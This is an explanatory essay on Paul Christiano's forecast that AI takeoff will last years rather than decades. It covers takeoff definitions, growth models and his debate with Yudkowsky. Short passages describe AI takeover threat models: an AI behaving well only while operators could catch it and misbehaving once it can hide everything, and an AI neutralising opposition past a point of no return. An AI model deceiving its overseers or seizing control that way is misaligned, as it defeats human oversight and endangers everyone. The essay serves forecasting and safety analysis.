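# Paul Christiano's claim that AI will go from large impact to a transformed world in years, not decades

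## What Christiano wrote and what the claim measures

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from an important technology to an overwhelmingly powerful one. People who study the subject have argued for years about how long it will last. The length matters because governments and safety researchers can adjust as they go if takeoff lasts forty years, but will mostly have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand if it lasts two. In June 2022, in a short entry in a long list, Paul Christiano wrote that it would probably take years, possibly months, and in any case far less time than most educated people seem to assume.

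Christiano works on alignment, which means building AI systems that reliably do what people want. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. His list was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was for many years the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

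On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives more than forty numbered points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would be so hard to survive. He called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" in the preamble. About two weeks later, Christiano (2022) replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, written in what he called "the same rambling style". He listed 19 agreements, then a longer list of disagreements labelled "Mostly stated without argument". He later explained that he put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything is fine.

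### The text of agreement 8

The eighth agreement runs to three sentences and makes four claims, which do not all stand or fall together.

Christiano's claim is partly about what other people believe. He wrote that "the broader intellectual world" seems to "wildly overestimate" how long AI will take to go from "large impact on the world" to "unrecognizably transformed world". He did not say whom he counted in that world, and he cited no survey. He could be right about how long the change will take and wrong about what most thinkers expect, or the reverse. He listed the claim among his agreements with Yudkowsky, so he was not attributing the overestimate to him.

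Christiano then forecasts that the interval is "more likely to be years than decades". He gives no probability for either. A takeoff of thirty years is consistent with the forecast, though as the less likely outcome. The forecast also doesn't define where years end and decades begin, so it is unclear how to classify an interval of twelve years.

Christiano added that there is "a real chance that it's months". He again gave no figure, but the possibility matters for planning, because preparations that suit a four-year takeoff could be useless in a five-month one.

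Christiano also wrote that a short interval "makes alignment harder", and he did not think it was something "we are collectively prepared for". Nearby entries help explain why. In the ninth agreement, he observed that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and that they often settle disputes about method very slowly. In the eighteenth, he described the existing approach to alignment as, roughly, learning about the problem if it turns out to be real and improving from there. That approach needs time for many rounds of failure and repair. He wrote that if the problem is severe and "emerges quickly", it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance.

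Christiano gives no argument for expecting years in this entry; he had published his reasons four years earlier. He and Yudkowsky agreed that the transition would be short but disagreed about how much of it the world would foresee. Further down the list, Christiano called Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps in capability "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

### Where the clock starts and stops

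"Large impact" and "unrecognizably transformed" are vague, and Christiano did not define them in the post. He loosely defined them after a reader misunderstood him in the comments.

Christiano offered three possible markers for the start of the transition: AI increasing GDP by 10%, AI automating "a significant fraction of knowledge work", or a general feeling that transformative AI is near. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. His markers for the end were a singularity, meaning runaway technological progress driven by AI, or an economy that doubles every one to two years. He introduced both sets with "say" and closed them with "something like that", so they are illustrations rather than terms for a bet.

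The starting point is already a large change. World output grows by about 3% a year, so a 10% rise equals a little over three years of ordinary growth, on top of what would have happened anyway. Christiano said that AI's impact in 2022 was "very small compared to this standard", so by his own account the period he described had not begun when he wrote. Whether it has begun since is disputed.

The starting markers may also arrive at different times. Companies might automate a lot of knowledge work before the national accounts show much of it, and a feeling that transformative AI is near could come years before either, or come and go. Someone who measures takeoff from that feeling will get a longer takeoff than someone who measures from the 10%. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made a related complaint about the word AGI in an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She suspects that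 people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker system in mind, and that this lengthens their estimate of the takeoff that follows.

Both endpoints in Christiano's claim, Agreement 8, describe AI's impact on the world. One could instead measure how fast AI capabilities grow, which may give a different timeline if firms are slow to use capable systems. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a long modelling study, distinguishes the two.

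### Timelines are a different forecast

The reader who prompted the clarification had taken agreement 8 as a prediction about *when* transformative AI would arrive. Such forecasts are called *timelines*. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, draws the usual distinction between timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speed, which concerns how fast things change from there.

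The confusion was understandable, because in the same thread Christiano had guessed at about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. The reader pointed out that 40% by 2040 sounds like an expectation of decades. Counted from 2022, it was one, since he thought a singularity by 2040 was less likely than not. He also thought that once AI had begun to matter a great deal, the rest would probably follow within years. The two views are compatible because the first includes the wait before AI has a large impact, while the second covers only the time after that.

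He has since moved his dates much earlier. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the full automation of AI research "could easily take anywhere from several months to several years". Two months later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year unless the industry slows down. Superintelligence and a singularity are not quite the same event, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a third within one year is still a very different forecast from 15% within eight. The earlier dates do not require revising Agreement 8, since a transition can begin earlier than expected and still last as long as expected.

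The two quantities are separate but probably not independent. Another commenter told Christiano in 2022 that if he came to see a 50% chance of a singularity by 2030, he should also expect a faster takeoff. Cotra similarly notes that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science, which she uses as her starting point. But she thinks the combination to watch today is short timelines with a very slow takeoff. Many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but believe it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Agreement 8 contradicts only the second of these beliefs.

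### What "slow" means

The other common misreading comes from Christiano's reputation within AI safety for predicting a "slow takeoff". His definition of the term is consistent with a warning that the world could become unrecognizable within a few years, even though the phrase sounds like the opposite.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some "complete" four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling, or some equivalent upheaval, happens with no four-year doubling before it. He chose output because he thought its growth was a good barometer for AI's other effects, including military advantage. Some readers objected that economic output may track technological progress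 poorly.

An economy that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. So even the "slow" milestone, a doubling in four years, requires the world economy to grow about six times as fast as usual for four years.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would pass, because output that doubles in a single year, without having shrunk in the three years before, has also at least doubled over the four years that end at the same moment.

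A slow takeoff can be quick, as this invented example shows. Suppose world output has been growing at 3% a year, then AI speeds it up and causes all the growth above 3%.

| Year | Growth in the year | Output at year's end (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 112 |
| 2 | 16% | 130 |
| 3 | 22% | 159 |
| 4 | 30% | 206 |
| 5 | 45% | 299 |
| 6 | 65% | 493 |
| 7 | 100% | 986 |

Output doubles over the first four years and doubles within a single year only in the seventh, so this economy passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. By the endpoints of agreement 8, it still goes from large impact to transformed world in three to five years. AI's contribution passes 10% of GDP early in the second year, and growth reaches the pace of a two-year doubling in the fifth year and of a one-year doubling in the seventh. Christiano wrote in the 2018 essay that a slow takeoff would give policymakers some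 time to understand AI and respond, but that the process would "take place over only a few years".

The test and the forecast are still different claims. The test concerns the order in which the doublings come, so an economy whose growth rose gradually over sixty years would also pass. AI might instead add 10% to GDP, leave growth near normal for the next thirty years, and then double the economy in one. That takeoff would be fast by the 2018 test but would take decades as agreement 8 measures it. Accepting Christiano's "slow takeoff" therefore doesn't require accepting "years rather than decades". He already held both views in 2018, when he estimated that the gap between AI that produces 50% annual growth and AI that produces 100% would likely be years, "rather than months or decades". That gap covers only the last part of the interval in agreement 8.

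AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines estimates of world output back to prehistory and finds two precedents for a failure of the test, periods in which output doubled without having doubled earlier in four times as long or less. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The records for the older case are sparse. The industrial revolution is not on the list. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be a kind of break that the world economy has not seen for five thousand years. This is some reason to doubt it, though the precedent of agriculture shows that such breaks are possible.

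Much of the confusion over the word "slow" comes from an older usage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He was also timing a different change, from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he modelled its speed as the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. This model does not include GDP. On Bostrom's scale, both the "years" and the "months" of agreement 8 are moderate, and "slow" describes the decades-long outcome that Christiano thought less likely. An early reader of the 2018 essay complained that "slow takeoff" suggested to him science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades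 and society has had ample time to get used to them.

Cotra's 2026 post draws the contrast without using GDP. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the acceleration comes only after AI has also automated the physical side of its own production, such as chipmaking. Even on this view, she writes, the world goes from automated science to something "unrecognizably sci-fi" in "a matter of years".

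## Why a slow takeoff could still take only years

In the 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated, Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already made strange, where "probably everyone is already freaking out".

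Christiano expected the world economy to spend some time growing at 30% a year. He was arguing against the view that growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year". He pointed out that a slow takeoff makes AI matter earlier, since it brings more upheaval in the years before superintelligence, whenever that arrives.

This argument supports a gradual takeoff but doesn't establish how long it would last. A slightly worse AI could come thirty years before the better one and still be the system that transforms the world. Scott Alexander made a related point in 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, writing that the side of Mount Everest has no sudden jumps if you go millimetre by millimetre, but is a terrible place to ski. To conclude that takeoff will take years, not decades, Christiano also needs a reason to think that developers will move quickly from the slightly worse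 system to the much better one.

### Why Christiano expected no sudden jump

Christiano thought history mostly supported his view, because people usually build a poor version of something before a good one, and the poor version usually has much of the good one's impact. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He took most seriously the counterargument that chimpanzees and humans have fairly similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If AI follows the same pattern, a system slightly worse than a transformative one will be nearly useless, and its successor will transform the world abruptly.

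Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness. The ability to do science was a side effect of selection for other things, and side effects can change suddenly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expected it to improve more steadily. In an October 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he said that "intensely domesticated chimps", bred to try their best to be good employees, would already have quite large economic value. Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's answer, and also the inference that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller impact.

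Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system can redesign itself, a slightly worse system could have done it a little earlier and more slowly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he denied that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, and predicted that AI would do research much as people do and gradually get better at it. In 2021 he had argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress will at first continue at about the pace humans had reached by then, because if AI were much faster, it would have taken over sooner.

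### Passing through the human range

In the tenth agreement of his 2022 list, Christiano wrote that there probably won't be strong technological hurdles "right around human level", and that AI will end up "wildly superhuman". Without such hurdles, there is no reason to expect progress to pause at that level. He extrapolated from the existing rate of progress and concluded that there would not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones. He thought AI could "very easily" go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority over a few years.

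If AI's output keeps multiplying, AI could go from doing a small share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does 2% of this work now, that the amount it does triples every year, and that the amount people do stays the same. AI's share is then about 6% after one year, 16% after two, 36% after three and 62% after four. For the first year or two, most people could reasonably think of AI as a minor tool.

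In the 2023 interview, Christiano gave another reason to expect AI to pass quickly through the human range. He said he would not be surprised if the difference between chimps and humans were smaller than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models released about three years apart. If so, a single new generation of models could bring a larger improvement than the one from chimp to human. He also expected the clearest evidence to come late. Forecasters can extrapolate from the jobs AI has taken over once it is doing real jobs, but he thought the world would by then be perhaps one or two years from "the end of days".

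Christiano didn't trust any of these extrapolations very far. He told Patel that he had "pretty big error bars" because it is hard to get from "this model seems much smarter than the last one" to "three more steps like that and it can do all research".

### How feedback shortens the last stage

AI can also speed up its own development, because more capable AI leads to more research and investment, which lead to more capable AI. A toy model (invented for illustration, not Christiano's) shows how this feedback affects the length of takeoff. Suppose the growth rate *g* rises in proportion to output raised to a power *a*. The time left before growth becomes infinite is then 1/(*a* × *g*).

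With *a* = 1, every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy growing at 10% a year takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the infinite series adds up to ten years. If growth starts at 20%, the total is five years.

| Growth now | Time left if *a* = 0.5 | Time left if *a* = 1 | Time left if *a* = 2 |
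|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67 years | 33 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Real growth would hit physical limits long before becoming infinite, so the formula gives only a rough date by which growth must stop following it. That date depends heavily on *a*, which nobody knows, and on the starting point chosen.

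The starting point matters a lot for agreement 8. One of Christiano's markers for "large impact" is AI raising GDP by 10%, which happens much earlier than growth of 10% a year. An economy that starts at 3% growth, with *a* = 1, is still growing at less than 5% a year when its output is 10% above the old trend. It then needs about 18 more years to reach the pace of a doubling every two years, which is closer to decades than to what most people mean by "years". So a feedback loop of this strength, acting on the whole economy, is too slow for Christiano's forecast, which requires AI to grow much faster than the economy around it.

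Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI's contribution starts at 10 and doubles every year, to 20, 40, 80 and 160. Total output grows by 9% in the first year, then by 17%, 29% and 44%. Within four years of AI adding 10% to GDP, output is growing fast enough to double in two years, and this growth path passes the 2018 test for a slow takeoff.

If AI's contribution doubles every four months instead, total output goes from 110 to 180 in one year and to 740 in the next. That makes the takeoff fast by the 2018 test, even though AI's contribution grew at a constant rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the more general point that while AI is a small part of the economy, it can improve gradually for a long time and have no major effect on GDP until it is about to transform everything.

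### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is an early attempt to estimate takeoff speed. The model is "compute-centric": it treats AI capability as a function of effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system, adjusted upwards as algorithms improve. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He then estimated how quickly developers would cross that gap.

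Davidson's middle estimates were a gap of about 3,000-fold and growth in effective compute of about 20-fold a year, so crossing the gap would take roughly three years. Astral Codex Ten reported that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The crossing time depends heavily on both inputs. It is six months if the gap is only tenfold and growth is a hundredfold a year, and sixteen years if the gap is a hundred-million-fold and growth is about threefold a year. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that the crossing would take less than a year, 50% that it would take less than three, and 80% that it would take less than ten.

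Davidson's three-year estimate is one of the closest to agreement 8 among those published in that period. Its starting point resembles Christiano's "significant fraction of knowledge work", and the model has no built-in jumps, so it supports the idea that gradual progress can be quick. But the three years measure capabilities rather than impact, so the transformation would take longer if firms were slow to adopt the systems.

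### When AI research speeds itself up

The last stage might not need the wider economy. If AI systems can do AI research, better software gives a developer more and better researchers on the same chips. A *software intelligence explosion* is runaway progress of this kind without additional hardware. Whether one can happen depends on the returns to research (*r*), meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

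If AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Suppose *r* is 2. Doubling the total research done so far makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do research four times as fast. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but at four times the speed it takes half the time. If *r* is 1, the work and the speed both double, so every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress gradually slows.

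The toy growth model, applied to software efficiency with *a* = 1 − 1/*r*, shows how sharply progress accelerates. In 2021 Christiano guessed that efficiency would double about once a year with human researchers alone, and perhaps every six months when AI was doing most of the work. Starting from a six-month doubling time, the model reaches the runaway point in about 17 months if *r* is 2, but takes more than four years if *r* is 1.2. So even a successful software intelligence explosion could take years if *r* is only a little above 1.

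In the 2023 interview, Christiano said that across industries it is "pretty good" for a field to double its efficiency each time it doubles its research. In AI, one can argue that each doubling of research has roughly quadrupled efficiency, which would be an *r* of 2. But he thought this figure was too high, because AI researchers have had a rapidly growing supply of chips and much of their work has gone into making use of each increase in scale. With a fixed supply, he expected them to run out of easy improvements faster. After that correction, he was "50 50" on whether a software-only explosion is possible.

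In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two possible bottlenecks, inputs that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit overall progress. The first is that training a new model from scratch takes months. The second is that testing research ideas often takes a lot of computing power, so a million automated researchers sharing one set of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

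Eth and Davidson thought developers could work around both limits. For example, a developer could use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model in less time. But if a bottleneck kept even a tenth of the research process at its old speed, the whole process could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI was at the rest.

### What Christiano has predicted since 2022

Christiano has given several forecasts since the 2022 list, but they are not updates to agreement 8. In the October 2023 interview, Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy. Christiano took this to mean capturing roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave the same odds he had given in 2022 for a singularity, including 15% by 2030. For it to happen by then, he thought AI would probably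 have to be doing human jobs within three or four years.

Patel noticed that this left only about two years between AI doing human jobs and the Dyson sphere. Christiano agreed, and said that a couple of years was perhaps on the long side compared with the estimates of Patel's other guests. He expected the gap to be weeks or months if counted from the point where AI can do all human cognitive work.

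The 2023 forecast covers an interval that starts later than the one in agreement 8 and ends far beyond it. Agreement 8 ends with an economy that doubles every one or two years. Industry that grew by a factor of a billion in two years would double thirty times, or about once every 24 days, so the 2023 forecast is more extreme about the last stage. But it leaves out the period between AI's first large impact and AI doing human jobs, which Christiano thought could be long. He gave roughly even odds that a model trained with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would still take a large amount of work to fit into many jobs.

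He also said that as long as AI is good at some parts of a job and people are needed for the rest, people limit how fast the whole job gets done, which "will tend to soften takeoff". He was about evenly split on whether takeoff would require building more power plants and chip factories, which would slow it further. For these reasons he gave only a 20% or 30% chance to the very fast, software-driven takeoff that the researcher Carl Shulman had described on the same podcast, and guessed that Shulman would say 60%.

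By September 2026 Christiano took that possibility more seriously. He wrote that the evidence was still "very uncertain", but that the feedback from automated research might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and limited computing power. If it is, six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence. The forecast is about algorithmic progress once AI research no longer needs people, so it could come true before AI had added 10% to GDP.

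In November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he meant systems "much better than humans at almost everything". He did not say how long AI would already have had a large impact on the economy by then, which we would need to know to test agreement 8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have given a similar picture in 2016.

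Christiano also seems to think a fast takeoff is more likely than he used to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave it about a one in three chance around the time of the 2022 list. In 2026 a commenter who had just spoken with him reported that he now put only 40% on a *slow* takeoff by his own definition. That report is second-hand, but it fits with what he has written about automated research. The change barely affects the forecast of years or months, since a faster takeoff would most likely shorten the interval, but it does weaken the other half of the 2018 argument, that weaker AI will have visibly transformed the world first.

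## The case that the world will look ordinary until late

Yudkowsky never accepted that weaker AI would visibly transform the world first. On 14 September 2021 he commented on Christiano's 2018 essay in a group chat, and the two then argued about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky complained that the essay wrongly described people like him as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". If so, AI would not add 10% to GDP before everyone died, and the interval in agreement 8 would have no visible beginning.

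### How a gradual cause could have a sudden effect

Yudkowsky granted that some weaker AI would come before the powerful one, but denied that it had to come years before or do much. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical. A reactor's behavior depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If that number is 0.999, a reaction that starts with a million fissions per generation dwindles to about 45 after ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 it grows to about 22 billion. So when Christiano argued that a weaker self-improving AI would come before a stronger one, Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour.

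Christiano thought it would mean years, long enough for the weaker system to take off first. In the reactor comparison, the neutron multiplication factor passes through 1.00001 as it rises, and at that level the reaction needs about 69,000 generations to double. So Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both a threshold and developers who move well past it before the slow growth just above it has time to matter.

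Yudkowsky thought that small changes in technology can bring large changes in ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, used mostly familiar components but still broke the trend in Go performance. He also asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions, suggesting that there was none. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large lab entering a field of lone programmers. He expected AI to be a crowded field by the time it mattered, with trillions of dollars invested and the easy improvements already made. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

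But investment doesn't always go to the methods that turn out to work. Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor worked at the edges of much bigger fields. He suggested that someone might similarly spend $1 billion on the method that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He said the method might instead be one that is already attracting heavy investment, and he expected everyone to die in that case too.

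He also gave a reason why an AI's behaviour could change overnight even if its ability to hide what it is doing improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it misbehaving. It loses that reason once it can hide everything.

### Why the economy might not notice

Yudkowsky thought many forces, mainly law and bureaucracy, push world output back towards its trend. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. He wrote that governments could raise output enormously by letting people move freely across borders and build houses, but that they forbid both and would also forbid AIs from building houses. He expected the trend to hold until an AI was powerful enough to get around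 governments altogether.

Christiano replied by listing things people are allowed to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. He thought some countries might refuse, but the whole world probably wouldn't. He also said AI could have a large impact even if most people didn't adopt it, because Google and its peers might grow to 10 or 20% of the US economy.

Christiano's argument seems stronger here, because Yudkowsky's needs regulation to hold almost everywhere. Regulation alone also can't produce an abrupt ending. If governments slow AI down and AI never overpowers them, the transition will be long, which would count against agreement 8 because the change would be too slow rather than too abrupt.

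### The search for a bet

Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's view made no predictions anyone could check in time. He asked for bets about 2025 and expected to win most of them. They tried Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, as a subject for a bet. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two.

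Christiano suggested an economic bet that world output would grow 10% in a single year "before doom", which he thought very likely. He noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win this bet until the world ended. Such growth was compatible with Yudkowsky's view, but Yudkowsky agreed that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's story.

In a later discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 4% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, so this one result favours Yudkowsky by at least four to one. It is evidence that abilities can arrive sooner than a careful gradualist expects, but much weaker evidence about the economy, since Christiano had also written that a gold medal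 could come well before any massive economic impact.

### What they share and where they part

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on the core of agreement 8, that the last stretch will be short and dangerous and that society is not prepared for it. They disagree about how much useful AI, warning and alignment research will come before that stretch.

Christiano expected coding assistants to speed up programming "very significantly before the end times". Researchers would then have fairly capable systems to study, failures to learn from, and AI help with their work. Yudkowsky expected a strange, powerful prototype that nobody had yet put to much use. He thought people would misread the warnings that did come, such as when an early AI learned to avoid things its operators would notice and dislike, and the operators were pleased.

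Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by Christiano's prediction that everyone would be "freaking out" by then. The world had in a sense freaked out about Covid, he wrote, and rich countries still hadn't scrambled to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. His argument that visible upheaval helps only if people respond to it well holds even if Christiano is right about growth. He imagined crude AI persuading voters to open borders and permit housing, so that world output doubles in four years, and thought everyone would still die afterwards.

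If Christiano is right, alignment researchers can do much of their work late, with better tools and evidence, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that they need to have mostly finished before they see anything dramatic.

### Christiano's own odds

Christiano took the abrupt outcome seriously, and soon after the debate he estimated a 30% or so chance of a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines. In a later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his estimate for a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but nearly all of that was for cases that only narrowly counted as fast. He gave less than 10% to scenarios in which AI skips the intermediate stages altogether.

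Near the boundary, output might double over five years and then again in one. That takeoff counts as fast under the test but still takes years. A transition of months would almost always count as fast, because it leaves no room for a four-year doubling. So the "real chance" of months in agreement 8 falls mostly within the 30%. Christiano gave no figure for it, but it was probably closer to the 10–20%.

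If the AI sector starts small, growth can stay ordinary for a long time before either kind of takeoff. Suppose AI starts at 1% of the economy and everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI's share of output if it doubles yearly | Growth of total output if AI doubles yearly | Growth of total output if AI quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% | 42% |
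| 4 | 13% | 9% | 115% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | |
| 6 | 36% | 24% | |
| 7 | 53% | 38% | |
| 8 | 69% | 54% | |

If AI doubles every year, growth in the third year is only slightly above the 5.5% that Christiano looked up for 2006–2007 during the debate. AI passes his 10% marker in the fourth year, and growth reaches the pace of a two-year doubling early in the eighth. The transition takes about four years, after three years of fairly normal statistics. This takeoff is slow by the test because output more than doubles between the end of year 3 and the end of year 7 and never doubles within one year. If AI quadruples every year, output doubles within the fourth year without a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff is fast.

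Christiano's reply put the dividing line at roughly threefold growth a year. If AI and people do the same work, their outputs add. If AI output also triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces 1/81 as much as people. AI growth alone almost doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary human growth carries it past a doubling.

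At the time, he thought AI's output was growing faster than threefold, which by this calculation implies a fast takeoff. He expected bottlenecks in human work and computing power to slow it down, and doubted that investment could keep growing at the same rate. However, most AI workers might go into AI research, in which case progress would speed up once AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others.

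### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thinks economic growth is a poor guide to what matters. He watches for the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. An AI could push the world past that point using different abilities from those that raise growth, and the delay before they take effect could also differ. Companies might need years to deploy a new technology widely enough to affect world output, while to take control, an AI would only have to neutralise its opposition. He expects the world to pass the point of no return before growth accelerates, possibly years before.

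His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up only around 1850.

This is a good objection to Christiano's use of output as an indicator of military and other power, but it is weaker as a precedent for rapid change, since the conquests took about two centuries. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrives. Both arguments depend on how long deployment takes compared with the gap between generations of AI, which can't be determined from the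 history of output.

The two ancient precedents in the AI Impacts study, for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, bear on the narrower question of whether growth itself can skip the slower doubling. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong to think his test would rule out every plausible precedent, though he suspected that better data would show those early accelerations to be more gradual. In a near miss, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The study excluded this case because an earlier doubling had ended by 1200, after which output shrank. The clearest break took a thousand years, so the study offers little evidence about whether one could happen in a year.

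### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, which Yudkowsky called disingenuous. The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the impact to come later as counted from 2021, because they also expected superintelligence later.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for forecasts like his, in which progress is both gradual and quick. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, another forecaster, calls Christiano's doubling test "obviously arbitrary". He complains that people attach other beliefs to the word "slow", such as that alignment will be easier or that the public will have started paying attention.

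One proposal is to describe smoothness and duration separately. A takeoff is smooth if no system is a great leap beyond the one before, and short if it ends soon after it starts. It can easily be both. If the first transformative system takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train and a superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a developer whose computing power slightly more than triples each year can get from the first to the second in a year without any breakthrough. In these terms, Christiano expects a smooth, fairly short takeoff and Yudkowsky a sharp, very short one. Agreement 8 concerns only duration, which is why the two could agree on it. People may confuse a "short takeoff" with "short timelines", though.

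### Whose picture fits better so far

A reader who revisited both men's 2022 lists in 2026 concluded that events since then had fit Christiano's better. Models had improved step by step, and developers were training them on large numbers of short tasks and using them alongside people, much as he had described. There had been no sudden jump in ability, even though AI was already doing a lot of AI research. A commenter thought the gap between the two was modest and brought up the lost Olympiad bet.

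Sympathisers with Yudkowsky reply that the sharp change he predicted was supposed to start only once AI could do AI research on its own. Yudkowsky had described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end, and acknowledged that he and Christiano would both predict the near future by extending straight lines. If so, smooth progress so far is weak evidence for either view.

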